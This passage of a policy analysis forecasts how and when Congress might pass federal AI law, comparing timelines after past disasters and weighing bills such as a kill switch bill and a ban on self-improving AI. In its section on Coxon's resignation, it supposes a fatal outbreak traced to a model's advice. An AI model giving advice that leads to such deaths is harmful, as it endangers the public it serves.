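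A federal law passed by then would probably be narrow. Audits, incident reports and limited preemption look achievable, but a general duty of care or a licensing agency does not. The law would not replace every state law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Lawfare), Smith (2026) likewise expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state rules.

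#### A rushed law after a disaster

A disaster would shift more votes in Congress than any election. Congress passed the strict laws on medicines, cars and accounting almost unanimously, with as many as 99 senators in favor, well above the 67 needed to override a veto. George W. Bush signed a tougher accounting law than he had wanted, and Trump would face the same pressure.

Even the fastest of those laws took 87 days from the event that prompted it, and the slower ones took about eight months. For this Congress to finish a law at the slower pace, an AI disaster would have to happen by about May 2028. At the faster pace, the deadline would be early October. A later disaster would probably produce a law under the next president.

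Coxon's resignation suggests that alarm without victims is not enough to trigger legislation. It frightened senators and, together with calls from industry leaders to slow down, sent AI-related shares down around the world, but nobody was harmed and the attention lasted less than three weeks. An attack that shut hospitals or a fatal outbreak that investigators traced to a model's advice would be much harder to forget.

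After a serious accident, Congress would build a rushed law from whatever bills were ready, as it did in 1962. Members could choose from an updated FRONTIER Act, a kill switch bill and the September draft's power to block unsafe models, and they might add the ban on self-improving AI that Hickenlooper wants to consider. The law could easily omit preemption, because companies would have little bargaining power after a disaster. Developers that want one national standard would therefore do better to negotiate in 2027 than to bet on two more years without a serious accident.
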